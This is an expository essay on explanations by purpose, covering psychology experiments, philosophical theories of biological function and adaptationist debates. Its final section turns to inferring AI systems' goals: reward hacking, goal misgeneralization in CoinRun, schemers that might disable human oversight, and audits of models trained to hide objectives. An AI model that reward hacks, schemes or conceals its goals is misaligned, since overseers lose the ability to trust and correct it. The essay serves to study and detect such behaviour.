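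Participants weren't told of a function, but 78% of the explanations from those who read about a natural habitat cited one, such as camouflage, compared with 11% from those who read about an accident. Spots suit camouflage equally well in both cases, so fit can't explain the difference. People seem to look for a function when they think the history makes one possible.

In another study, all 200 participants learned a feature's current benefit, for example that having many spots gave animals better camouflage. In one version, the spots gave this benefit in the animals' natural habitat. In the other, an accident had recently moved the animals to a very different environment, where the spots happened to be useful. Camouflage there could not have helped to produce the spots.

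Participants chose which of the five animals was most typical of its kind. Those who read about the natural habitat chose animals with more of the useful feature than those who read about the accident did. The difference disappeared when they were asked about the animals a hundred generations later. Foster-Hanson and Lombrozo had expected people to think the function would have had time to shape the animals by then. So people judged the same useful feature differently depending on whether its usefulness could have produced it.

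But under both histories, participants agreed more that the animals ought to have the useful feature than that they ought to have the opposite one. People can apparently treat a feature that works well as a standard for what an animal should be like, even if its usefulness played no part in how the animal came to have it.

Neither study settles the dispute about explanations. In the first, people gave their own explanations, and in the second, they judged what was typical and what ought to be the case. Nobody was asked to accept or reject an explanation by purpose, and neither study compared a function that suits a feature with one that doesn't.

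### An experiment that varies both

A more decisive experiment would vary fit and history separately and ask people whether they accept the explanation. It could use Liquin and Lombrozo's yugrens, animals with large paws. Half the participants would read that the paws are for balancing on rocky ground, a good fit, and the other half that they are for detecting predators, a poor fit.

The history would come in three versions. In one, yugrens with larger paws were better at the task and therefore left more offspring. In another, most of the yugrens with small paws happened to live in a valley that flooded, and the ones with large paws survived only because they lived elsewhere. The third would not mention the past. The table shows how often people should accept the explanation if fit is evidence of history, a shortcut, or enough by itself.

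| Fit | History in the story | If fit is evidence | If fit is a shortcut | If fit is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | The function helped | Often | Often | Often |
| Poor | The function helped | Often | Often, unless they skip the history | Seldom |
| Good | Accident | Seldom | Seldom, unless they skip the history | Often |
| Poor | Accident | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
| Good | Not stated | Often | Often | Often |
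| Poor | Not stated | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |

The claims make the same predictions when the history isn't stated, so we can't use the unwarranted explanations to decide between them. Their predictions differ only when fit favors accepting an explanation and history doesn't, or the reverse. Lombrozo and Carey's accident stories combine a good fit with an accidental history, and the low acceptance there is what we would expect if fit is evidence of history.

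However, those stories included no poorly fitting purpose for comparison. If fit is only evidence of history, people who know about the accident should reject both purposes equally often, because fit no longer gives them evidence about the history. If they still accept balancing more often than detecting predators after reading about the flood, fit counts for something by itself. The 17% who accepted the purpose in the accident stories might include people for whom it does. But 8% accepted the true but irrelevant answer there, and with 36 participants the gap between 17% and 8% is only three people.

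The study would need two additions to distinguish people who treat fit as evidence of history from those who use it as a shortcut. One is to make some participants hurry, since people are more likely to skip the history when they have little time. The other is to ask whether the yugrens would still have large paws if large paws didn't help with balancing, as Lombrozo and Carey asked about Fred's gophers. Among participants who read nothing about the past, those who treat fit as evidence should say no whenever they accept the purpose, while those who use a shortcut might accept the purpose but have no consistent answer to this question.

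The experimenters could also ask people for a verdict, reveal the flood, and then ask them again. People who had taken the fit as evidence of history should change their minds. This would directly test when and how people overrule good fit, which Liquin and Lombrozo say is still an open question.

It would be hard to give a feature a convincing history of evolving for a purpose while keeping its fit to that purpose poor. To persuade readers that large paws evolved for detecting predators, the researchers would have to explain how they help, perhaps by picking up vibrations in the ground. But readers who believe that will also think that large paws suit the job. The same may be true of the peacock's feathers once people know about the courtship ritual. The researchers would therefore need fit ratings both from people who had read the history and from people who hadn't. If those who had read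 it gave higher ratings, then knowing how a thing arose also affects how well people think it fits.

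## Whether good fit is a sound reason to believe in a purpose

Most people who see that thick fur keeps an animal warm would conclude that the fur is there for warmth. Whether they should depends on what it takes for fur to have a purpose, which philosophers dispute, and on how often a good fit misleads people, which biologists dispute.

### Theories of function

Many philosophers of biology think that a thing's function depends on its past. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends Millikan's view that things get their "proper functions" from what earlier copies did. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander, 1991) defends a version for biology, in which a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Both views resemble Wright's conditions, but Millikan denies that she is following him. Wright thought a heart could be there because hearts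 pump now, and she doesn't see how a fact about the present could have caused something that already exists.

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) defines a part's function without reference to its history. We can explain how a factory makes a product by saying what each worker on the assembly line does, and Cummins thinks biologists explain bodies in the same way. A part's function is the ability we cite for it in such an explanation. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood.

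In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) propose a forward-looking theory, on which a feature has a function if it makes a creature more likely to survive in its natural habitat. A function is then like fragility, which a glass has even if it never breaks. Most bees never use their stings, for instance, but the stings still have a function.

These theories usually agree, but they come apart in some unusual cases.

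| Case | Millikan and Neander | Cummins | Bigelow and Pargetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart of an accidental duplicate | No function | Pumping | Pumping |
| A heart too diseased to pump | Pumping | No function | Doubtful |
| A penguin's wings | Flying or swimming, depending on how much of the past counts | Swimming | Swimming |

### Duplicates, diseased hearts and penguins

Suppose that scattered molecules accidentally form an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate's heart pumps just as well as the original's. But nothing about the original helped to produce it, so it isn't a copy of any earlier heart in Millikan's sense, and on her theory it has no proper function. Many people find this absurd. Bigelow and Pargetter raise the same problem with a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On the historical theory, no heart or eye in that world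 has a function.

Millikan accepts the consequence. She compares the duplicate's heart to fool's gold, which competent speakers may call gold although it isn't. Her definition is meant to identify what lies behind the cases we call purposes, as chemists did when they found that water is H2O. It isn't meant to match every reaction we have to an imaginary case. Neander disagrees about method, because she thinks that analysing the concept of a function matters. She therefore has to answer the well-known objection that William Harvey discovered the heart's function in the seventeenth century without any idea of natural selection. She replies that the concept to analyse is the one biologists use today.

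Millikan says that nothing nearly as complex as the duplicate has ever come about without the right kind of history, so in our world the right sort of present form and abilities is "an infallible index" of a proper function. Litmus paper turning red shows that a liquid is acidic, but it isn't what makes the liquid acidic. In the same way, she thinks, a thing's present properties can show that it has a purpose without giving it one.

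This is a strong defence of fit as evidence, but it covers only complicated things such as bodies and goal-directed mechanisms. Rocks easily become pointy without any history of that kind. Even for a complicated organ, knowing that it must have some function doesn't tell us which one.

A diseased heart is a harder case for theories that ignore the past. We call the heart diseased because it can't do what it is supposed to do, so it must still have the function of pumping. But Cummins says a part has the function of pumping only if it can pump. He allows that people may say a device is for preventing accidents even though it can't prevent any, but he thinks they are then referring to its designer's intentions, which have no place in the sciences he is describing.

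Nor can we say that a diseased heart has its function because it looks like a healthy one. Millikan points out that a piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one. And a can opener built on an entirely new principle may look like no other can opener and fail to work, but it is still a can opener. So resemblance to things that do the job is neither enough to give something a function nor necessary for it.

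Bigelow and Pargetter can say that a healthy kidney in a dying body keeps its function because it would help the creature survive if the other organs were working. It is less clear what they should say about a heart that wouldn't pump in any body. They might appeal to what most hearts do, but *Function and Probability* gives an example from Neander that counts against this. If a disease blinded 75% of people, the function of eyes would still be to see.

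Changes of use cause more trouble for the historical theory. Penguins swim with wings that their ancestors used for flying. If a wing's function is whatever first made wings spread, a penguin's wings are for flying, which seems wrong. According to *Teleological Notions in Biology*, some theorists distinguish the first spread of a trait from its later maintenance. Godfrey-Smith has defended a theory in which a trait's function depends on its recent history. Penguins that swam badly presumably left fewer offspring, so on that theory their wings are for swimming.

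Under Bigelow and Pargetter's theory, a new use can count as a function immediately, which sometimes makes the theory too permissive. Doctors listen to the sound of the heart to diagnose illness, so the sound now helps people survive, and the theory seems to imply that hearts make it in order to alert doctors. Bigelow and Pargetter concede that this sounds wrong. They reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and would be there whether or not any doctor listened. That is a good reply, but it relies on the benefit making no difference to whether the sound exists, which is the kind of fact historical theorists care about.

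### Why a thing is there and how it works

Whichever definition of "function" we choose, we still have to ask what a function explains. Cummins imagines a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic and stuck there. For centuries the local people have told the time by its shadow. Cummins says that telling the time is the stone's function, but this doesn't explain why the stone is there, since nobody put it there to cast a shadow. So although his definition depends only on what a thing does now, it doesn't support the idea that a good fit is enough to explain why something exists.

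Cummins goes further than the historical theorists, because he denies that natural selection lets a function explain why an organ is there. His example is the contractile vacuole, a small sac that pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some marine species have the sac too, although their problem is losing water. The organisms have it because their genes specify it, and Cummins argues that the mutation that first specified it occurred regardless of what the sac would do. Selection then removed some of the organisms with other genetic plans, but it didn't create the plan for the sac.

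He is right about the first mutation. But people who ask why zebras have stripes usually want to know why the whole species has them, not how the first stripe appeared. Garson gives the historical theorist's answer that stripes deterred biting flies and so spread by natural selection. Selection also affects which plans appear later, because once a slightly useful sac is common, there are many more organisms in which a further mutation could improve it.

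Bigelow and Pargetter think their theory explains more than the historical one. They argue that if a feature has a function only because it has helped creatures to survive, we can't say without circularity that it survived because of its function. On their theory the feature has its function from the start, and this can explain why it later becomes common. Mitchell (1995), in *Function, fitness and disposition*, objects that they don't address the explanatory problem that philosophers developed historical theories to solve. The objection has some force, because the explanation of today's eyes has to be that earlier eyes made survival more likely, and we can't establish that by examining only what eyes do now.

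Millikan doesn't regard Cummins as a rival, because she thinks he is defining something other than purpose. Clouds function as rain-makers in the water cycle, which helps to explain how soil stays moist, but clouds have no purpose. In a later paper Millikan calls it "quite pointless" to argue over the one correct analysis of function. That seems right about the word "function", but a part's role in a system doesn't explain why the part is there.

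Mossio and colleagues (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to answer both questions without referring to evolution. They argue that a part has a function if it helps to maintain a living system that in turn maintains the part. The heart keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart supplied and repaired. This would explain why the heart is still there, and it seems to give the duplicate's heart a function once it has kept the duplicate alive for a while. It doesn't explain why people have hearts in the first place.

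### What the frog is trying to catch

Even if we know a feature's history, we may not know exactly what it is for. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in their natural surroundings are usually flies. The habit spread because frogs that had it ate more. It could be for catching flies, food, or small dark things. Ancestral frogs caught all three with the same snap, so the history of selection fits each answer.

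When a frog snaps at a lead pellet that an experimenter has rolled past it, the frog has failed if the habit is for catching flies, but it has succeeded if the habit is for catching small dark things. A historical theory is supposed to let us identify malfunctions, but it doesn't seem to here. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that natural selection can't settle what an animal's mental states are about.

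The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a thing and selection *for* a property solves part of the problem. He describes a toy in which balls fall through layers of holes, and only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their colour doesn't help them through. Likewise, being dark doesn't make a fly nourishing, and catching small dark pebbles would not have helped any frog to survive.

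But the frog's snap also starts a chain of effects. The frog catches a small dark thing, and so catches a fly, which feeds it and helps it have offspring. Each link helped the habit to spread, so Sober's distinction doesn't single out one of them. Historical theorists choose different links. Millikan says that the frog's perception is about food, because the rest of the frog needs it to lead to food. Neander says it is about small, dark, moving things, because the frog's visual system can detect those. Kingsbury, in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, argues that the details of Millikan's theory are enough to answer objections of this kind. Since Millikan and Neander start from the same history and reach different answers, they must be relying on something more than the history.

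This objection doesn't give fit an advantage over history, because the frog's tongue is equally suited to catching flies and catching small dark things. It also doesn't affect most disputes about purposes. For example, whether the frog is after flies or food, its tongue clearly didn't evolve for swimming.

### Reading function from form

Biologists can rarely watch a trait evolve, so many have used the fit between form and function to infer what a trait evolved to do. In 1964 the palaeontologist Martin Rudwick set out a method for doing this with fossils. The researcher thinks of a function the structure might have had, then works out what structure would perform that function best, given the materials the animal was made of. Rudwick called this ideal structure the "paradigm". The researcher then compares the fossil with the paradigm and repeats the procedure for other possible functions.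 The closer the fossil is to the paradigm, the better it would have performed that function.

He applied the method to brachiopods, shelled sea animals that filter food from the water. In some fossil species the two halves of the shell meet in a zigzag line. A zigzag gap is longer than a straight one, so the animal could take in plenty of water through a narrow opening that kept out large grains of sand. This standard of structure-function fit is much stricter than a rating from 1 to 7. However, the method shows only what a structure could have done, and researchers can test only the functions they think of.

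George Williams argued in his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection* that biologists should call something an adaptation only when they have to, after showing that it performs its supposed function with enough precision, economy and efficiency to rule out chance. A fox that walks to a henhouse through deep snow makes a path that saves it effort on the next trip, but nobody should conclude that fox paws are for packing snow, because any foot would flatten snow, while paws suit walking in many detailed ways.

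Williams's standard makes fit much better evidence of a purpose. A loose fit, like that between paws and snow, often arises without a purpose, but a precise fit between many parts, like the lens, iris and retina of an eye, is very unlikely to.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin thought that biologists usually settled for much less. Their 1979 paper begins with the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Each contains a mosaic that fits it closely, with a man at the bottom pouring water into the narrowest part. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets spaces like these, and the artists designed the mosaics to fit them. But the fit is close enough that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics.

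Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of dividing animals into separate traits, inventing a use for each, and inventing another whenever the first one failed. They used the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* as an example. The animal may well have used them for something, such as getting up from the ground. But its ancestors had longer front legs, and the legs may have become small as a side effect of growth that made the head and hind legs larger. In that case, their use doesn't explain why they are small.

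Gould and Lewontin's objection is a good one against inferring a purpose from any plausible use, as people do when they accept that rocks are pointy to keep animals off. It is weaker against Williams, who already insisted that a benefit alone is not evidence of adaptation. Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection produces adaptations, but they wanted biologists to consider other explanations before choosing one.

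### When the fins didn't do what they seemed to

In a 1995 essay on inferring function from structure, the biologist George Lauder argued that biologists often can't tell from an animal's form even what that form does now, except in a general way. Muscles move bones only when nerves activate them, so animals with very similar skeletons can move differently.

Many sharks, for example, have a tail with a longer upper lobe, and pectoral fins that stick out like aeroplane wings. On the traditional account, the tail pushes the back of the shark upwards as it swims, and the fins provide lift near the front so that the shark doesn't tip into a dive. The fins look very well suited to that job.

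In a 2000 study, Cheryl Wilga and Lauder tested this on leopard sharks. They filmed the sharks swimming in a tank with a current and used a laser to track tiny particles in the water behind the fins. A fin that produces lift pushes water downwards, which leaves a recognizable pattern in the flow. When the sharks swam steadily at the same depth, their fins produced almost no lift. The sharks seem to get lift at the front by tilting their bodies slightly upwards. They did use the fins to start rising or sinking.

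So people who relied on the shape of the fins were right that sharks steer and balance with them, but wrong about what the fins do during ordinary swimming. This supports Lauder's claim that form is a better guide to general functions than to particular ones. The mistake seems to have happened because biologists knew how aeroplane wings work and judged the fins by their resemblance to wings, although a shark, unlike an aeroplane, can bend its body and change the shape of its fins.

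### What else biologists need to know

In a 1983 reply to Gould and Lewontin, Ernst Mayr agreed that biologists had often argued badly, but defended asking what a structure is for, since that question had led to most of what physiologists know. On this view, good fit suggests an explanation that biologists should then test. The philosopher Robert Brandon listed what they would need for a complete explanation of an adaptation in his 1990 book *Adaptation and Environment*:

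- evidence that natural selection took place
- an account of why some variants did better than others in that environment
- evidence that offspring inherit the differences
- information about how the population was divided up and how its members mixed
- information about which version of the trait came first

Fit helps mainly with the second of these. Biologists seldom have all five, but they can often learn much more than the trait alone shows. For example, people have suggested that zebras have stripes to hide from predators, to confuse them, to keep cool or to recognize each other. Tim Caro and colleagues compared these ideas in 2014 by mapping where the living species and subspecies of the horse family occur. Striped animals lived where biting flies were a problem, but the maps did not consistently support the other explanations.

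The comparison shows a correlation, and the horse family has only seven living species, so it doesn't prove that flies caused the stripes to spread. But it is better evidence than good fit. Garson says that researchers don't yet fully understand why flies avoid landing on stripes, so they couldn't have chosen this explanation just because stripes looked obviously suited to keeping flies away.

### Purposes without a designer

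If biologists establish that eagles have wings for flying, it doesn't follow that anyone designed the wings. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, argues that science teachers have confused these two claims. Teachers often treat it as a mistake when a student says that we have hearts in order to pump blood. Kampourakis thinks the statement is acceptable, and that any mistake is in how the student thinks hearts came about.

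Kampourakis imagines green and brown beetles living in brown surroundings, where after some generations all the beetles are brown. A student might say that God or Nature made them brown so that they could hide, or that they turned brown because they needed to hide. The correct explanation is that the brown beetles could hide from birds, which ate the green ones. All three explanations refer to hiding, so telling students not to mention purposes would rule out the correct one too. According to Kampourakis, students first infer that a feature exists for what it does, and then infer why that is so. He accepts the first inference and objects when the second leads to a designer or to the animal's needs.

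He also suggests how teachers could show students that explaining features by needs is inadequate. A student may say that sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because animals have the features they need to survive. But then it is hard to see why sharks have gills while dolphins, which also live underwater, have lungs and must come up for air. Natural selection can explain this, because dolphins descend from land animals that already had lungs.

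Kampourakis is right that citing a function isn't a mistake in itself, but his first inference isn't always sound. Someone who thinks noses exist to hold up glasses is wrong even if they don't believe in a designer. He recognizes elsewhere in the essay that a feature exists in order to do something only if selection favoured it for doing that. He suggests that teachers might nevertheless assume functions come from selection, because otherwise students may attribute them to design. This may be a useful simplification in a classroom, but it would make the inference from fit look safer than it is.

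He leaves it to future research whether students can learn the difference between design and selection. Ware and Gelman (2015) give his diagnosis some support. They report that students' mistakes about purposes typically involve treating selection as if it worked like design, for instance by overlooking the differences between individuals that selection depends on.

Other evidence suggests that many students have no particular history in mind. Trommler, Gresch and Hammann (2017), in *Students' reasons for preferring teleological explanations*, gave 353 German high school students explanations of ten facts about the human body, and the students preferred explanations by purpose to causal ones. The 26 students interviewed often said they liked these explanations because the functions were familiar and relevant. They were largely unaware of the difference between giving a cause and giving a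 purpose. Such students may have no belief in a designer for a teacher to correct, because they may not have thought about where hearts came from.

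## What behaviour and training each show about an AI system's goal

Developers can record an AI system's training history, which consists of the data, rewards and updates that gave the system its present behaviour. We can use this record to answer many of the questions that biologists can only approach by comparing species or studying fossils, because nobody recorded how hearts evolved. But we can't always tell from it what the system is trying to do.

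Developers train many AI systems partly by reinforcement learning. The system tries something, and a program or a person gives the result a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then slightly changes the system's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. After many rounds, the system mostly does things that have earned reward.

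Behaviour that arises in this way meets Wright's conditions. Suppose a game-playing program has learned to jump over pits. Jumping brings it points, and it jumps because jumping has brought it points before, so the jumping has a consequence etiology, as a trained cat's bar-pressing does. This is true even if nobody wanted the program to jump, because the algorithm keeps whatever scores well, much as Fred gave all his gophers the claws that sold. Systems sometimes earn reward in ways their developers never wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. That behaviour is also there because of its effects.

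But explaining why the program jumps doesn't show that it is trying to get points, or even that anything inside it represents points. The training algorithm uses the reward to change the weights, and the program may never receive its score as an input. It could be following a fixed routine, or pursuing something that was correlated with the reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares this with human evolution. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

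### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' main example, presented at a machine learning conference in 2022, was CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else earned any. A program generated the levels, so the agent (the system playing the game) couldn't memorize a route. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

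After training, the agent reliably reached the coin. Its behaviour suited the goal of getting coins very well, but it suited the goal of running as far right as possible equally well. Anyone judging by fit would have said that the agent was trying to get coins.

Neither the agent's moves in the training levels nor its rewards show whether its goal was to reach the coin or to run right, because an agent with either goal would have made the same moves and earned the same rewards. The agent earned points only by reaching the coin, which seemed to favour the coin as its goal. But running right had also led to points every time, so the updates could just as easily have strengthened a tendency to run right as a tendency to seek coins. Natural selection similarly leaves open whether the frog's goal is to catch flies or to catch small dark things.

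Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but it pursued the wrong goal.

The agent might still have been heading for the wall, where the coin had always been. The researchers tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It went through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

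| Possible goal | Coin at the right end | Coin moved | Wall it can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs right | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Runs right | Runs to the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Runs right | Runs to the wall | Goes through |
| What the agent did | Ran right | Generally ran to the wall | Went through |

The system also had a second part, the critic, which estimated how many points were coming. The algorithm used these estimates to train the part that chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Training on the same rewards had produced one part that kept going right and another that put the highest value on being at the wall.

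A score alone could have hidden the problem by suggesting partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, since a player running right often hits the coin by accident. The agent's small advantage may have come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than a player who couldn't see it would have, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

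When they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent got the moved coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a different group, reports that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level. So training history is very informative if it includes the situations the agent met as well as the rewards it earned. Someone who knew that the coin had never moved during training would have known to test the agent with the coin somewhere else.

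Sometimes only a test can show which goal an agent has learned. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. The developers may have intended it to seek lines, but everything it had earned points for was both yellow and a line. When it was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

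The case for judging a system's goal by its behaviour is practical. People mostly want to know the goal so that they can predict what the system will do, and outsiders can often observe only its behaviour. In 2024 MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how goal-directed a system is by how well we can predict its choices if we assume it is trying to bring about a certain result. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, explain the measure with a mouse in a maze. For the goal of getting cheese, the mouse scores lowest if it wanders at random and highest if it always takes the best path to the cheese. The measure applies a stricter version of the judgment of fit to actions.

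A high score on such a measure doesn't mean that the system has the goal its developers intended. Langosco and colleagues compared whether a system's path through a small grid better fitted an agent seeking some goal or a device following fixed rules. The probability of being an agent was 0.9999 both for a system that reached the goal and for one that went to where the goal had been during training. It was only 0.07 for a system that got stuck when it started from a new place.

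Conversely, a low score may only mean that a system is incapable of reaching its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a system's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with an inaccurate ruler. Suppose, using invented numbers, that random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, that the model could reach 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and that it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.5/3, or 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated how well each model could do by separately testing skills such as measuring.

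Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements before they started building. Because the researchers had told the models what to do, the experiment shows how hard a model works towards a known goal but can't reveal an unknown one.

In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers try to find a system's unknown goal by observing what it does and working out what reward would make that behaviour the best choice. But different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a robot gets ten points for reaching the kitchen. If we also give it five points whenever it enters the hallway and take away five whenever it leaves, the extra points cancel out on every route to the kitchen, ignoring the usual practice of counting later points for slightly less. The robot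 will take the same routes as before, so we can't tell from watching it which reward it is pursuing.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a proof of this that Magnac and Thesmar first gave in 2002. In the standard model it covers, an expert's behaviour reveals the reward only up to adjustments like the hallway points, which depend on the situation and not on the action. These adjustments make no difference to behaviour while the surroundings stay the same. But if the kitchen were locked and the robot could end its run in the hallway, only the robot with the extra points would have a reason to stop there.

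Researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models that developers trained on people's ratings of their answers. *Learning from Failures* (2025) accepts that infinitely many rewards could explain the same behaviour, and uses cases of failure to rule some of them out. *IR³* (2026) compares a model's answers before and after this training and infers a higher reward for the kinds that became more common. This method uses some of the training history as well as behaviour, but it assumes that training shifted the answers in proportion to their reward. *IR³* also acknowledges that several rewards could still lead to the same behaviour.

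Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that goal-directedness can't be an objective property of a system, because a goal can be more or less specific in endless ways. In their example, the mouse might want this cheese or any cheese, and might want it now or be content to eat it later. They think a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well the researchers' formal model fits the system.

The answer does depend on which goals researchers think to compare, but people rarely need a complete description of a goal. Langosco and colleagues needed only to distinguish running right from getting the coin, and they could do that by moving the coin. Whether the agent wanted the coin for its colour or its shape would matter only in levels where that colour and shape appear on different objects, and researchers could build those levels too.

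Much recent work on AI safety follows this approach of changing the situation. The UK's AI Security Institute says that worrying behaviour often has an innocent explanation. For example, a model that deletes important files may have misunderstood conflicting instructions. The institute therefore varies features of the model's environment to see which ones affect the behaviour. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that cataloguing what models do can't separate motives that produce the same behaviour, so researchers also need interventions and evidence from inside the model.

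In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who can put a system in any situation could, in theory, identify its goal by experiment alone, but only if the system always acts in the best way for its goal and keeps doing so in every new environment. Agents built on language models are unlikely to do either. They add that a system with a bad goal might behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal.

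### Inferring a goal from training

Researchers can also start from what training rewards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains a model that applies the idea of selection to "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever drives an AI system's behaviour. A pattern that leads to highly rewarded actions during training is more likely to survive and to influence what the system does once people are using it. Researchers can therefore look for the patterns that would do most to cause their own selection. They don't need to catch the system misbehaving to do this, which helps if it might behave well only during tests.

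The model applies Wright's idea to motives. A motive is there because of what it made the system do, and any motive that made the system do the right things could have survived. The post describes three kinds of pattern that would lead to the same behaviour in training:

- Fitness-seekers want the reward, or the influence that comes from being selected, for its own sake.
- Schemers want influence in order to achieve some long-term goal, so they behave in whatever way gets them selected.
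- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that only appears to pass its tests.

A system that really wanted reward, a schemer and a kludge would all reward hack whenever that increased their reward, but they could behave very differently later. If capable, the system that wanted reward might find ways of getting it that nobody had anticipated, and the schemer might try to disable human oversight. The kludge would be unlikely to pursue any unfamiliar strategy competently. So a developer who sees a system cheating on tests can't tell from the training history how dangerous the cheating is.

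Even so, the training history is evidence against some motives, since one that regularly reduced the system's reward would probably not have survived training. The history also shows which motives training failed to separate, and therefore what to test. In CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned either to seek the coin or to reach the end, and moving the coin helps show which it learned.

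What a system learns also depends on which goals are easy to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or can be achieved more often. They found an example in a game that rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they reversed the numbers, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. This fits their expectation, but the evidence would be stronger if they had predicted which substitute the agent would learn.

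The post on behavioural selection also says that its model leaves out important causes. An AI system might change its motives by reflecting on them, and this might matter more than selection. The post predicts that cultural processes will matter too once systems can communicate and remember better, because much of what people want comes from culture rather than evolution. If so, a complete record of training would not be a complete history of the system's motives.

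### Looking for the goal inside

Researchers can also look inside a system for something that represents a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model has an internal state that appears before the action, allows different ways of carrying it out, and lasts until the action is complete. Its main model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, had to write code for several small tasks in order, such as checking a list for palindromes.

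The researchers found 122 attention heads (components that gather information from earlier in the text) whose output encoded the model's next task. When they fed this output into a separate run of the model and asked what operation was under way, the model described the coming task correctly more than 90% of the time, even three tokens (short pieces of text) before the code for it began. When they inserted the output into a run that was writing in another programming language, the model carried out the same task in up to 96% of cases. They counted partial matches as successes.

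This is much stronger evidence of a goal than behaviour that merely suits one. But the tasks came from the instructions in the prompt, so it shows that the model represents what someone has just asked it to do, not the reward from its training. The model also seems to work out the goal repeatedly by rereading the instructions rather than storing it. Sen Sharma and colleagues say that this counts as having a goal on some philosophical accounts and not on others.

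They also tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. That training had made the model give bad advice about other things too. When a user wrote that they were fed up with their husband, the readout suggested drastic action before the model began its reply, while the readout from the original model was milder. This is closer to detecting a motive that comes from training, but it is only an illustration, and the readouts don't always match what the model goes on to write.

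Arghal and colleagues used internal evidence to interpret a model's mistakes. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in a grid. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers could also partly reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where it placed itself and the goal, and its moves broadly agreed with those positions. So before we take a wrong move as evidence of a second goal, such as getting keys, we should check whether the model was simply wrong about where it or the goal was.

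Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system avoids their objection. To train a detector for goals, researchers must start with systems they already consider goal-directed and hope the detector generalizes to others. What it detects will therefore depend partly on their choice of examples.

### A goal that the system was trained to hide

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues describe an "auditing game" in which they trained a language model to exploit flaws in how people reward such models, and to conceal that objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

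So auditors can uncover a goal that a model doesn't admit to. But four teams are too few to show which kind of evidence is most useful, and people can't play the game again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tests AI agents on the same game, which they could play many times from the same starting point. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal activity. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%.

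Searching the training data and using the internal tools were key to winning the game. That supports using training history as evidence of an AI system's goal, but Anthropic warns that AI agents fail in ways people don't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so these tools may matter less to human teams. The researchers had also developed the agents on this game, which may have made the agents look better than they are.

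Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to confess it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5% of attempts. With the best additional tool, which had another model write many openings for the model being tested to continue, the success rate rose to 58%.

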